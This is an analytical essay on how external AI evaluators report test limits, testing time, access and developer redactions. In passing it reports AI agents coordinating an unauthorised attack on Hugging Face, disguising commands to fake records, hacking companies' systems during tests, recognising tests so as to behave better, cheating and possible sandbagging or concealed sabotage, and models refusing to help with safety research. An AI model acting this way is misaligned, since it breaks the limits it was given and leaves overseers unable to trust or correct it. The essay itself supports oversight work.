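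Some people also take a five-hour time horizon to mean that the model can be trusted with any task of up to five hours. The model fails about half the time on tasks of that length, and METR notes that some work is worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more. The Decoder handled this well in its report on Opus 4.5. It told readers that the time horizon at an 80% success rate fell to 27 minutes, which is less than a tenth of the headline figure.

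The same article also said that METR's test "only covers 14 samples". The original study used about 170 tasks, so the 14 probably refers to tasks in one range of lengths. If so, a valid warning about thin data became an incorrect one.

A third mistake is to apply the figure to all kinds of work. METR measured it mostly on software and research tasks. When METR applied the same method to tasks where a model operates a computer by looking at the screen, the time horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter.

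The list's author still stood by the long-run trend of one doubling every six to seven months. The trend covers several orders of magnitude, so a large error in any one data point hardly changes its slope. But news coverage of a new model focuses on that model's data point, and the newest points are the least certain because the strongest models have solved many of METR's hardest tasks. METR (2026) also found that the results for recent models were becoming more sensitive to choices in the analysis. Fixing one modelling mistake lowered recent models' time horizons by up to 20% and affected earlier models less.

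In a note on scientific communication, METR (2025) explained how it chose to report a randomised trial in which experienced programmers worked more slowly with AI tools than without them. METR feared people would conclude that AI was useless for programming. It could have emphasised a finding it thought more robust, that the programmers had overestimated how much AI helped them. But it decided that playing down a real, measured slowdown would be misleading if its own views about AI turned out to be wrong.

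METR put as much context as it could into the title and subtitle of the main chart because it expected many people to see only the chart. It also writes its own summaries at several lengths, from one sentence up to the full paper, because otherwise people who know less about the work would write them. METR admitted that it had not done this well enough for the time-horizon study. The paper discussed the limits at length, but METR wished it had been clearer about them in the blog post, since many readers thought a result about automatically scorable software tasks applied to all tasks.

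This is sensible advice, but METR did not report testing whether readers understood the improved chart better. Five months later, its researcher was still correcting the same misreading of the time horizon. METR has since put a caveat into a title as well. The full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) ends with "and are getting harder to measure", which a writer who shortens the title will probably cut.

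### What research on warnings has found

Research on financial audits gives some reason to doubt that caveats would prevent false assurance even if every one reached its reader. In *An Empirical Study of the Audit Expectation-Performance Gap* (1993), Brenda Porter surveyed auditors, company officers, financial journalists and members of the public in New Zealand about what auditors should do and how well they did it. She attributed 34% of the gap between expectation and performance to unreasonable expectations, 50% to duties that people could reasonably expect of auditors but that the standards did not require, and 16% to auditors falling short of existing standards.

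Better explanations can remove only the first of these parts. Nobody has measured whether AI evaluation resembles financial auditing in this respect. If it does, most of the gap will remain until evaluators do more, however clearly they describe their work.

*The expanded audit report* (Hatherly, Innes and Brown, 1991) compared MBA students who read a traditional short audit report with students who read a longer one that explained the auditor's role. The longer report changed how students understood the audit, but it also improved their view of matters that the new wording did not address, perhaps because the explanation made them feel better about the audit in general. An evaluator's long and candid list of limits might similarly persuade readers that the whole evaluation was rigorous.

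In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore asked people to estimate how much money was in jars of coins. The estimators saw each jar only briefly and from a distance, and received advice from someone who had examined it closely. Some advisers earned more when the estimator guessed accurately. Others earned more when the estimator guessed high, and the researchers told only some estimators about this conflict of interest.

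Advisers with an incentive to push guesses up gave more biased advice when the estimators knew about the conflict of interest. They suggested about $20.20 on average when the conflict was secret and about $24.20 when it was disclosed. Estimators who were warned discounted the advice by about $2.70 more, which was not enough to offset the $4 increase, so their average guess rose from about $16.80 to $18.10.

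Cain and his colleagues proposed two reasons for the advisers' behaviour. Advisers may exaggerate because they expect people to discount their advice, and they may feel freer to mislead someone who knows about the conflict of interest. The same researchers found similar effects with estimates of house prices in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011).

Later experiments found limits to this result. Koch and Schmidt, in *Disclosing conflicts of interest* (2010), found that the perverse effect weakened when participants gained experience and advisers had a reputation to protect. Church and Kuang (2009) found that disclosure reduced bias when recipients of the advice could also punish biased advisers. In *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sah and Loewenstein let advisers choose whether to accept a conflict of interest, and those who knew they would have to disclose it were more likely to avoid it.

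An evaluator that publishes under its own name for years is more like an adviser with a reputation than a student in a one-off experiment. So I would not expect METR's disclosure of its ties to developers to make its reports more favourable. The other half of the finding is more worrying for evaluators. Readers can believe a warning and still adjust too little, because they can rarely tell from it how large the correction should be.

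### What evaluators could do about it

One remedy is a standard conclusion box at the top of every report, short enough for a news story to quote in full. For Opus 5.5, it might read: "METR spent ten business days testing whether this model would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic. It did not assess alignment or compliance with Anthropic's policies." METR already opens many reports with a note on its independence and a summary, but evaluators have no common format for the conclusion. A box would also make omissions easier to spot, since readers could compare it with the developer's version.

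Evaluators could also insist on approving how developers quote them, which already happens in part. METR drafted a summary of its Opus 5.5 evaluation for the system card, Anthropic had the chance to edit it, and METR signed off on the final text. But METR mentions approving only that text. The card's executive summary and the launch post, which more people are likely to read, left out the limits.

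Accountants have rules about how companies present their work. Under International Standard on Auditing 720, an auditor must read the rest of a company's annual report and consider whether it is inconsistent with the audited accounts. In the United States, a company that names an accountant as having certified part of a registration statement for new securities must file the accountant's written consent. An AI evaluator could ask for similar contract terms covering every passage that mentions its work. The terms would also have to cover phrases like "external testing", because the developer might respond by not naming the evaluator, as Anthropic did in its executive summary.

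Finally, evaluators can correct misquotations in public. METR has done related work, such as denying that it is an auditor, fixing its own modelling mistake and publishing a list of misreadings of its chart. When it reviewed the Opus 4.6 sabotage report, METR promised to publish an updated review if Anthropic's public version changed in ways that materially affected METR's opinions. That promise gave Anthropic a reason not to make such changes.

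Evaluators do not appear to have an established practice of promptly correcting developers or news outlets by name. Such corrections would be more useful than a general list of misreadings, because they could reach people who were still discussing the model. They would also be more awkward, since an evaluator that needs a developer's permission to test its next model has a reason to let small distortions pass.

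## Reporting poor test conditions and declining to conclude

Careful wording can't make up for a weak test. If an evaluator spent three days with an early version of a model and found nothing, readers learn very little from even a perfect summary of the result.

### What a test needs

An evaluator with little time can run its standard tests, but it can't find out why the model failed a task, fix its tools and try again. When METR tested OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini models in April 2025, it used only simple scaffolds (the software that gives a model tools and lets it work in steps). METR expected more effort to bring out better performance, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*.

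The number of days can also overstate how much testing took place. In July 2026, Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported that researchers often share a single connection to the model with other testers and soon reach its usage limit. Some tests are very expensive to build. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that his company would have to buy unpublished software vulnerabilities to build a harder hacking test, and these can cost $50,000 to $100,000 each.

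Developers often keep improving a model while outsiders test it, so a clean result for an early version applies to the released one only if nothing important changed in between. Evaluators can sometimes check this afterwards. UK AISI tested an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, and Anthropic reported that the institute later confirmed its findings seemed to hold for the final model.

Most commercial models refuse dangerous requests, and developers often add filters that block harmful answers. If these safeguards are on during a test, a clean result may show only that the safeguards withstood one tester for a few days. AI Lab Watch, a blog about AI companies' safety practices, argued that evaluators should get somewhat deeper access than users will have, because if evaluators with that access can't get the model to do something dangerous, users probably can't either. Google gave outside testers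 only safety-trained versions of Gemini 1.0 Ultra and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and it also left the filters on for Ultra. Evaluators need the safeguards on to measure how well they work, so a thorough assessment would include tests with and without them.

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on new examples. It matters most if someone might steal the model or the developer plans to release it openly, because anyone with the model's files can retrain it to stop refusing. A test without fine-tuning gives almost no assurance against that danger. Google did not allow fine-tuning in either of the Gemini tests.

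An evaluator also needs to see the model's full chain of thought, because a model that can't do a task and a model that fails on purpose get the same score. When METR evaluated GPT-5, it had an AI system review the model's reasoning. METR said the review helped it determine that the model was unlikely to be underperforming deliberately, and revealed many cases of cheating.

Even the full reasoning can mislead evaluators if training has taught the model to leave things out. Only the developer knows how it trained the model, so METR asks about training in its assurance checklist. Evaluators also rarely see how a company uses its own models. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) notes that most outside evaluations have had no access to developers' live internal systems. These evaluations therefore reveal little about what a model could do with the tools and permissions it has there.

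Evaluation awareness can weaken a clean result even when all other conditions are good, because a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers edited the reasoning of OpenAI's o3. When they removed passages about being tested, the rate of covert misbehaviour rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. In a separate comparison, they inserted such passages and the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%.

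Apollo Research concluded that evaluators who see only a model's outputs must assume that the model is always aware that it is being tested and that this materially affects the results. The experiment supports a weaker claim, since o3 still misbehaved often enough to be easily noticed. The distortion is more likely to mislead evaluators when misbehaviour is rare. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of real tasks but only 1% of test tasks. An evaluator who runs 100 tests has a 37% chance of seeing no misbehaviour, compared with 13% if the model behaved as it does in real use.

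### How much time evaluators got

In 2023, the public learned about the poor conditions of METR's GPT-4 test from OpenAI, because METR was under a nondisclosure agreement. OpenAI wrote that METR would still have to fine-tune the model and test the final version before anyone could reliably judge the released model's dangerous abilities.

By September 2024, METR was also publishing the limits of its own tests. It had spent six days with OpenAI's o1-preview. It found that o1-preview and o1-mini did no better than the best public model it had tested, but warned that it "could not confidently upper-bound their capabilities".

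For *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, the blogger miclchen used Claude Opus 4.6 to collect what developers and evaluators had disclosed about testing times, then spot-checked the results. The table shows some of these figures.

| Model | Released | Evaluator | Reported time |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days, with an earlier version |
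| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | About a week |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 15 days (OpenAI) or three weeks (METR) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | Three weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | UK AISI | Less than a week |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days |
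| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

The two figures for o3 and o4-mini agree if OpenAI counted only business days. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most risks and methods, and none of these evaluations took that long. METR got access to GPT-5 four weeks before its release but had to deliver preliminary results about a week before the release.

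Some testers told Axios that they now get far less time than they used to, in some cases days instead of weeks. UK AISI's three days with Opus 4.6 fit that account. However, METR had ten business days for Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, more than it had for several models in 2024 and 2025. The table includes only evaluations whose length was disclosed, so it can't show whether testers generally get less time than before.

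METR's warning about o3 and o4-mini reached readers better than most caveats do because TechCrunch put the short testing time in its headline, and a complaint about time is easy to understand. But "three weeks" means little to people who don't know how long the testing should take, so it would help if evaluators reported both the time they had and the time they needed.

### Six days at OpenAI

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the investigation's limits in unusual detail. It covers the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents coordinated on an unauthorised message board. Two METR employees and a Redwood Research employee under contract to METR spent six days at OpenAI's offices trying to find out how the agents had behaved and why.

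The seven questions METR agreed on with OpenAI did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a broader pattern, how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, or whether its planned fixes were adequate. The investigation also covered only 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI has said that its agents had used such message boards in training since May and continued to compromise the company's systems after 13 July.

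METR couldn't run the main model involved in the attack. OpenAI had deactivated it and said its own researchers couldn't use it either, so METR couldn't test how the model would have acted in other situations. METR also had to ask OpenAI for data instead of searching the company's systems itself.

The data consisted of about 1,300 transcripts, many of them extremely long, and more than 70,000 messages and files. METR left much of the reading to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, and these agents often made mistakes. One missed a large amount of data for an early chart, and METR did not notice for some time. Sol was also one of the models that had taken part in the attack. METR saw no specific case of Sol lying in its analysis, but said it was not confident it would have caught one.

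In about 7% of the transcripts, an agent had also faked part of the record by disguising commands as something else. All the examples METR found were small and obvious tests of the technique, but better disguises would have been harder to find.

METR's openness about gaps in its data improved the investigation. OpenAI originally planned a two-day visit and supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. METR described the problems with this selection in its draft reports, and OpenAI invited the team back twice and eventually provided a much fuller set. METR estimated that this set covered a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board. If METR had not mentioned the gaps in order to seem more thorough, it might have had to rely on the smaller selection.

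OpenAI could still take credit for an independent investigation while keeping important questions out of it. A commenter on the version posted to the online forum LessWrong, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, made this complaint and asked for the kind of access the US National Transportation Safety Board gets when it investigates accidents. METR published the scope of its work, but someone who hears only that independent experts investigated the attack won't know that they never assessed OpenAI's safeguards.

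### Apollo's refusal to assess Claude Opus 4.6

METR still answered most of its questions about Hugging Face. Apollo Research decided it could not reach a conclusion about the alignment of Claude Opus 4.6.

Anthropic gave Apollo early versions of the model on 24 and 26 January 2026 and released the finished model on 5 February. In preliminary tests, Apollo found no egregious misalignment, but the model's output often included remarks that it might be in a test. Apollo thought it could learn little about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments, which it expected to take significant time, so it gave no formal assessment. Apollo said in a statement it co-wrote for Anthropic's system card that its testing should not count as evidence for or against the model's alignment.

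So Apollo declined to draw a conclusion both because the model recognised tests and because it had too little time to design experiments that might have avoided the problem. According to miclchen, Apollo has indicated that it had even less testing time than the dates suggest.

UK AISI tested the same model for three working days and published its findings with a list of limitations. It saw no attempts to sabotage AI safety research, but warned that the model might attempt sabotage only very rarely, or wait until it was highly confident that nobody would catch it. It also said that evaluation awareness made the results less certain and that it had tested only a few scenarios.

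Its figures show how hard evaluation awareness is to measure. Opus 4.6 mentioned being tested, without being asked, in only 2.3% of interactions, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5. But when the institute asked directly, Opus 4.6 identified a single test conversation as a test 45.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for Opus 4.5. An evaluator who counted only spontaneous remarks would have concluded that awareness had fallen, although the model had become better at recognising tests. Apollo saw a high rate of spontaneous remarks, perhaps because its tests were easier to recognise.

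UK AISI's approach gave the public more information than Apollo's. For example, UK AISI found that Opus 4.6 refused to help with safety research in 26% of interactions, compared with 60% for Opus 4.5, which is useful to know even if the sabotage tests were weak. But finding no sabotage after three days with a model that often recognises tests is little evidence that the model won't commit it. Apollo made this clearer by declining to conclude than UK AISI did by reporting "no instances" and then a paragraph of limitations.

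Anthropic released the model anyway. Apollo's statement appeared on page 119 of a system card of more than 200 pages, and the abstract, which called Opus 4.6 well aligned, did not mention it. *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated*, a critique on LessWrong, objects that Anthropic treated an alarming result as a procedural footnote. This is partly fair, because people who read only the abstract would not learn that a leading outside evaluator had been unable to judge the model's alignment. But Anthropic did publish a statement that Apollo had endorsed, and it admitted that its work with Apollo had not produced conclusive results.

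Three months later, Apollo set out the access it thinks evaluators need. It asked for the model's full reasoning, permission to fine-tune the model, versions with fewer safeguards, and the model's activations (the internal numbers it computes while producing an answer). It also proposed that outside evaluators get as much access as the developer's own testers, unless the developer can show that they don't need it.

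That last proposal might have helped with Opus 4.6. Anthropic's researchers had suppressed some of the model's internal signals of being in a test, and certain kinds of misaligned behaviour became somewhat more common. If Apollo had been able to do the same, it might have had findings to report by the release date.

Apollo would itself benefit from these changes. Deeper access also means that outside evaluators hold more confidential information that could be leaked or stolen. METR disclosed in *Updates* (2026) that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, although it believes they obtained nothing sensitive. Apollo suggests that evaluators could do the most sensitive work in isolated environments, but says researchers still have to work out the technical details.

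### METR's review of the automated-research argument

Evaluators who review a developer's argument depend on the quality of the developer's evidence. In May 2026, METR (2026) published a review of what Anthropic wrote about automated research in its February 2026 risk report. METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but did not accept Anthropic's argument for that conclusion.

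Anthropic no longer had tests hard enough to settle whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher. *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated* gives the example of a task on which the model, with an experimental scaffold, achieved a 427-fold speed-up, exceeding the 300-fold speed-up that Anthropic equated with about 40 hours of expert work. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey that asked 16 employees whether the model could replace such a researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it.

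METR pointed out that the lowest answer employees could choose was "unlikely", which the survey defined as a chance below 50%. Someone who thought the chance was 40% would have given the same answer as someone who thought it was 0.1%. Even if all 16 employees had chosen "unlikely", Anthropic could not have concluded from it that the risk was very low.

In fact, five of the 16 initially chose something else. Anthropic contacted them and then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. METR thought it was risky to follow up only with people whose answers implied more danger, because they might feel pressure to change their minds. It saw no sign of strong pressure in the summaries it received. One of the five never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up, and Anthropic counted the missing answer as a "no".

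The survey's purpose and wording may also have influenced the answers. Employees knew that Anthropic would use the survey to decide whether the model needed stricter safety measures, and the table with the main question referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see". METR also doubted that people can judge AI's effect on their own work, because the programmers in its earlier trial had misjudged it.

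Two of METR's objections would apply even to a perfect survey. Anthropic had tried to rule out full automation of AI research, but AI could speed up progress enormously without it, for example by doing all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people only chose the overall direction. Anthropic had also assumed that AI research would be automated before research in other dangerous fields. METR thought this was probably right but wanted an explicit argument for it.

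METR agreed that the risk was very low, but based this on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and on months of public use without credible reports of the model automating a field of research. It said it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only the evidence in Anthropic's report.

Anthropic responded by privately sharing more evidence, including examples of mistakes that Opus 4.6 had made. METR found this helpful but still needed outside evidence to be persuaded. METR also expected Anthropic to make two corrections to the public report: stating that one employee had never directly answered, and adding the word "modest" to the description of the improved tools. Assuming Anthropic would make these corrections, METR revised its review. It dropped one significant objection and one minor one but kept its main criticisms of the survey and the argument.

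METR began the review a month after Anthropic released Opus 4.6 and published it two months after that, so the review could not have influenced the release. It is more useful for judging later models. If Anthropic used the same argument for a model that could automate research, a similar survey might not reveal the danger.

### Warning, refusing to conclude or turning down the work

An evaluator facing poor test conditions can publish its results with a warning, state publicly that it won't draw a conclusion, or turn down the work. Publishing with a warning gives the public the most information and is usually easiest for the evaluator, which has something to show for its effort and stays on good terms with the developer. The developer can also say that outsiders tested its model, and many people will hear that but not the warning.

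A refusal to conclude is harder to use as reassurance because it contains no overall result to quote. Someone could still repeat only the reassuring part, such as Apollo's mention in its statement that it had found no egregious misalignment. Refusing also takes some courage. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that evaluators depend on developers for voluntary access and so "have to stay on their good side". In its Hugging Face investigation, METR admitted worrying that its report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders to investigate serious incidents. This worry affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions, but METR stood by its conclusions.

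So far, evaluators do not seem to have lost much by being blunt. After METR criticised the automated-research argument, Anthropic still gave it early access to Opus 5.5, and METR also lists reviews of two sections of Anthropic's next risk report. Anthropic said it remained interested in working with Apollo. But these are only two cases, both involving the same developer and well-known evaluators. A small evaluator that is easier to replace might fare worse.

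If an evaluator turns down the work, the developer can't use the evaluator's name, and the evaluator's staff can work on something else. But the public learns nothing unless the evaluator announces its decision, and the developer may hire someone less demanding. The evaluator also loses the chance to find a problem, so even a rushed test can be worth running if the evaluator is free to report what it finds.

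Evaluators could also publish every problem a test reveals, but decline to draw conclusions from the test if it was too weak to count as evidence of safety. For example, UK AISI could have published its figures on refusals and test recognition for Opus 4.6 while declining to draw any conclusion about sabotage.

Refusing to draw a conclusion would be less awkward if evaluators announced their minimum conditions in advance, such as 20 business days of testing and access to the final model and its full reasoning. A developer that offered less would know from the start that it could not get a reassuring conclusion, and would have less reason to take the refusal personally. But evaluators would need to agree on a common minimum, or developers could choose the evaluator that asked for the least.

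## Publication rights, redactions and silent withdrawal

Evaluators usually have to sign an agreement with the developer before they get early access to a model or confidential information about it. They can then warn the public about a weak test, or openly decline to draw a conclusion, only if the agreement allows it. Its terms therefore affect which findings the public sees.

### Who can suppress what

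The table lists the possible terms, from those that protect readers least to those that protect them most.

| Terms | What the developer can suppress | What the evaluator can leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Full confidentiality | Everything, sometimes even the fact that a test took place | The evaluator publishes nothing |
| Publication after approval | The whole report, or any part of it | Anything |
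| Publication with redactions | Non-public facts, but not the conclusions | Anything |
| Publication without approval | Nothing | Anything |
| Duty to publish | Nothing | Nothing that the duty covers |

Real agreements often mix these terms, for example by protecting an evaluator's conclusions but not the facts behind them. A right to publish also leaves the evaluator free to stay silent, and none of the agreements described below seems to include a duty to publish. An evaluator that wants to keep a developer's goodwill can therefore drop an unwelcome finding without breaking any rule.

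### Secrecy and approval

METR did its early tests of GPT-4 and Claude under nondisclosure agreements that limited what it could tell outsiders, though it published an account of the tests in March 2023. Under the confidentiality policy it described in February 2026, only the researchers directly involved in testing an unreleased model may know which developer made it, and they refer to the model by a codename, such as "playful-panda". Staff may use only public information when they comment on developers, and METR warns them that even confirming it lacks access to something can reveal information.

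These rules help METR get access, because developers worry about leaks. But they also make some false assurance harder to correct. If people wrongly assume that METR has tested a new model, staff who follow the policy may be unable to tell them otherwise.

In 2025, developers still reviewed some of METR's reports before publication, as OpenAI did with the one on GPT-5. Sato, the METR employee who discussed the redactions on LessWrong, listed three things that METR had removed:

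- further details and specific wording of the assurance checklist
- some longer extracts from the model's reasoning
- some context about an interim report that METR had sent to OpenAI on 1 August, about a week before the release.

He considered the review reasonable for a report that METR did not intend as formal oversight. The list supports his statement that the removals did not change METR's conclusions, but some of the removed material would have helped readers check those conclusions. METR had used GPT-5's reasoning to judge that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose, and longer extracts would have let others judge this too. More context about the interim report might have shown what OpenAI knew when it decided to release the model.

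METR accepted similar terms for its 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage report. Anthropic checked the text under a mutual nondisclosure agreement and changed nothing. Both sides informally understood that the check was to prevent leaks, not to approve conclusions about risk.

METR had the same informal understanding with OpenAI when it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, and says the review led to no changes in its conclusions or tone. It also told readers that OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information.

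An informal understanding protects an evaluator only while the developer chooses to honour it. Outsiders can't know whether OpenAI would have let METR publish a finding that Sol was too dangerous to release. METR's good experience with its published reports doesn't prove that OpenAI would have, because a report that a developer blocked would not be among them.

Developers still use approval rights. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed their review or redacted any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers made only minor changes after its feedback. They had taken on the work before Anthropic announced new terms for independent evaluators, and they expected different terms in future.

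Anthropic's new terms divide evaluators into three tiers, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Those in the middle tier have more access and can publish without approval. Anthropic can require them to make redactions, but they may challenge these in public. METR is in the highest tier, which has similar publication rights to the middle tier and much deeper access. Anthropic says it cannot veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or the company's practices.

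Anthropic requires the evaluators who see the least to get approval before publishing. This suggests that the tiers also reflect how much Anthropic trusts each evaluator, since a rule meant only to protect secrets would more likely apply to those who see the most. SecureBio, which is in the lowest tier, may be a special case because it works on biological and chemical weapons, where published details can be dangerous. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom after its current review.

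Sometimes developers publish outsiders' criticism of their work. OpenAI asked outside assessors to review how it had tested the worst-case risks of gpt-oss, its openly released models. It then published which of their suggestions it had adopted and why it had rejected the others. Readers can judge these decisions, but they have to trust OpenAI to describe the rejected suggestions fairly.

### The terms of the Frontier Risk Report

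METR negotiated much more freedom for its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026, which covered the internal AI agents of four developers. It first wrote a private report for each company. Each company then decided which of its non-public facts METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report. The public report is more than 300 pages long, according to Neal & Leroy, the law firm that advised METR on the agreements.

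The companies had no right to approve the public text. METR sent them a draft as notice a week before the planned publication date and made clear that it was not asking for permission. After they commented, METR made minor edits for accuracy and added some information.

However, each company could redact or anonymise any non-public information about itself. It could also leave the exercise at any point before approving the use of such information, without METR telling the public that it had left. Since METR wrote the private reports before it asked for that approval, a company could apparently have read METR's opinion of its safety and then left.

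Four companies stayed to the end. There is no evidence that any others took part and withdrew, but under these terms the public could not have found out if they had. If the companies with the worst results had withdrawn, the published findings would make the industry look safer than it was.

METR was unusually open about how its need for good relations with the companies had affected its work. It gave this need as a reason for offering the silent exit and for setting a relatively high bar for opposing redactions. It also tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies, and sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment.

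Any careful author would cut a weak and irrelevant claim, but if METR would have kept a flattering claim of the same quality, the report makes the companies look slightly better than the evidence justifies, and readers can't tell by how much. The lack of comparisons is probably a bigger problem for readers. Without them, it is hard to tell which company controls its agents worst, and the most careful company gets little credit.

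METR stands by its conclusions, though it said it had not designed the pilot to provide robust accountability. One reader commented under METR's Substack post that METR needs the relationship more than the companies need the evaluation. This is a fair description, since companies took part voluntarily and there might have been no report if they could not withdraw silently. The option of silent withdrawal also makes it less risky for a company to try an untested process, but that argument will weaken as companies learn what such an assessment involves.

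### What silence and edited reports tell a reader

The earlier example of 100 models, 20 of them dangerous, can show how much suppression matters. Suppose evaluators test half of the models without announcing which, and their tests catch 60% of dangerous models and never raise a false alarm. Of the 50 tested models, 10 are dangerous. The tests catch six of these, and the other 44 tested models, including four dangerous ones, get clean reports.

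If developers withhold all six bad reports, the public sees 44 clean reports and nothing about the other 56 models. Those 56 include the six that failed and 10 dangerous models that nobody tested, so 16 of 56, or 28.6%, are dangerous. A reader who sees no report on a model should raise the estimated chance that it is dangerous from 20% to 28.6%. A clean report still lowers that estimate to 9.1%, because withholding the bad reports doesn't change which models receive clean ones.

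In general, if evaluators test a share *t* of all models, the prior chance of danger is *p* and the detection rate is *d*, then

$$P(\text{dangerous} \mid \text{no report}) = \frac{p(1-t) + ptd}{(1-t) + ptd}$$

Now suppose that the developers let every report appear but edit half of the bad ones to look clean. Three more dangerous models then seem to have passed. Of the 47 models with clean reports, seven are dangerous, so a clean report lowers the estimate only to 14.9%. If developers edit a share *e* of the bad reports, the chance that remains after a clean report is

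$$P(\text{dangerous} \mid \text{clean report}) = \frac{p(1-d(1-e))}{1-pd(1-e)}$$

This is the earlier formula for a clean result with *d* replaced by *d*(1−*e*). Editing half of the bad reports therefore weakens the evidence from a clean report as much as reducing the share of dangerous models the test catches from 60% to 30%.

Editing is also harder to notice than withholding, because readers who have a report have no reason to think anything is missing. An evaluator with little bargaining power should therefore insist first that the developer can't change the evaluator's conclusions, even if that means giving way on other terms.

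Publishing earlier versions also helps. When METR revised its critical review of Anthropic's February 2026 argument about automated research, it published both versions, with an appendix explaining the differences. Readers could see what had changed after Anthropic's response.

Reports also go unpublished for innocent reasons, such as delays or a lack of staff. Suppose such problems stop 11 of the 44 clean reports, including one about a dangerous model, while developers still withhold all six bad ones. Then 67 models have no report, and 17 of them (25.4%) are dangerous.

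If evaluators announced every test at the start, readers could learn more from a missing report. They could ignore the 50 untested models and look only at the 17 that were tested but have no report, seven of which (41.2%) are dangerous. Readers would be more suspicious of a developer that withheld a report, so the developer would have more reason to allow publication.

The public did hear in advance about METR's investigation of Anthropic's agent incidents. Some Claude models had hacked into three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests, after a mistake gave them access to the open internet. Anthropic found these incidents by reviewing 141,006 test sessions. It later discovered a fourth incident in a set of sessions it had missed.

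Anthropic disclosed the fourth incident on 9 September 2026 and said it had engaged METR to investigate. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*, METR would get transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and employees could share confidential information with it. The initial agreement ran for eight weeks and could continue only if both sides agreed.

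If the eight weeks began with the announcement, they ended in early November. METR published two reports about Anthropic on 5 November, but these were about the speed of the company's AI research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* noted that this work was separate from the incident investigation. METR had not published its findings on the incidents by 20 November, judging by the list of assessments in its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*.

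A delay of about two weeks is little reason to suspect suppression. The two sides may have extended the work, and redactions can take time to negotiate. Anthropic's statement that it can't veto METR's findings on incidents is reassuring, if it covers this investigation. But if no report ever appears, people will be able to ask why, which they could not have done if a company had silently left the Frontier Risk Report.

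### Redaction summary statements

In a redaction summary statement, an evaluator tells readers whether the developer removed anything from a report that mattered to the findings. In the Frontier Risk Report, METR stated that, except where noted, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

The weakness is that METR alone judged what was important. It called this a subjective judgment and admitted that the companies had removed several interesting details that supported its main claims. METR did not think these removals were important enough to mention individually or to require qualifying the statement. Readers can't check that decision because they can't see the details. The good relations that made METR reluctant to oppose redactions might also have made it less likely to call them important.

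A fact that makes no difference to METR's overall view of the industry could matter a lot to a regulator who wants to know which company monitors its agents badly. And a summary statement covers only what companies removed from the report, so readers would not learn from it that another company had withdrawn.

METR gave readers more information in its 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage report. Anthropic showed METR the report with and without redactions and asked it to comment publicly on what kind of material the company had removed, whether the company's stated reasons were sound, whether it had balanced its own interests fairly against the public's, and whether any redaction mattered to METR's disagreements with the report.

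The redactions were fairly small and covered how Anthropic filters its training data and trains its models, how its models differ between generations, and the status of some internal research. METR found them justified on balance. It identified two that mattered to its assessment: an estimate of the growth in computing power behind Opus 4, and some details of how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic's public report mentioned that METR had received this information.

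Anthropic also marked each redaction where it occurred in the text, and METR confirmed this. Readers could then see which claims rested on hidden evidence, which they couldn't learn from a single sentence about the whole report.

By November 2026, the redactions were much more serious. METR had spent about 11 weeks studying how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, and estimated that the company was improving its models roughly twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens by disclosing that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk. The report also includes a table of the important evidence METR could and could not discuss, though METR found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they hid.

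METR concluded that it saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks that would prevent further acceleration, which matters for forecasting AI progress. But thezvi pointed out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic had redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks. METR said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have read it differently. The redaction statement made clear how much was missing, but readers still had to take the conclusion on trust.

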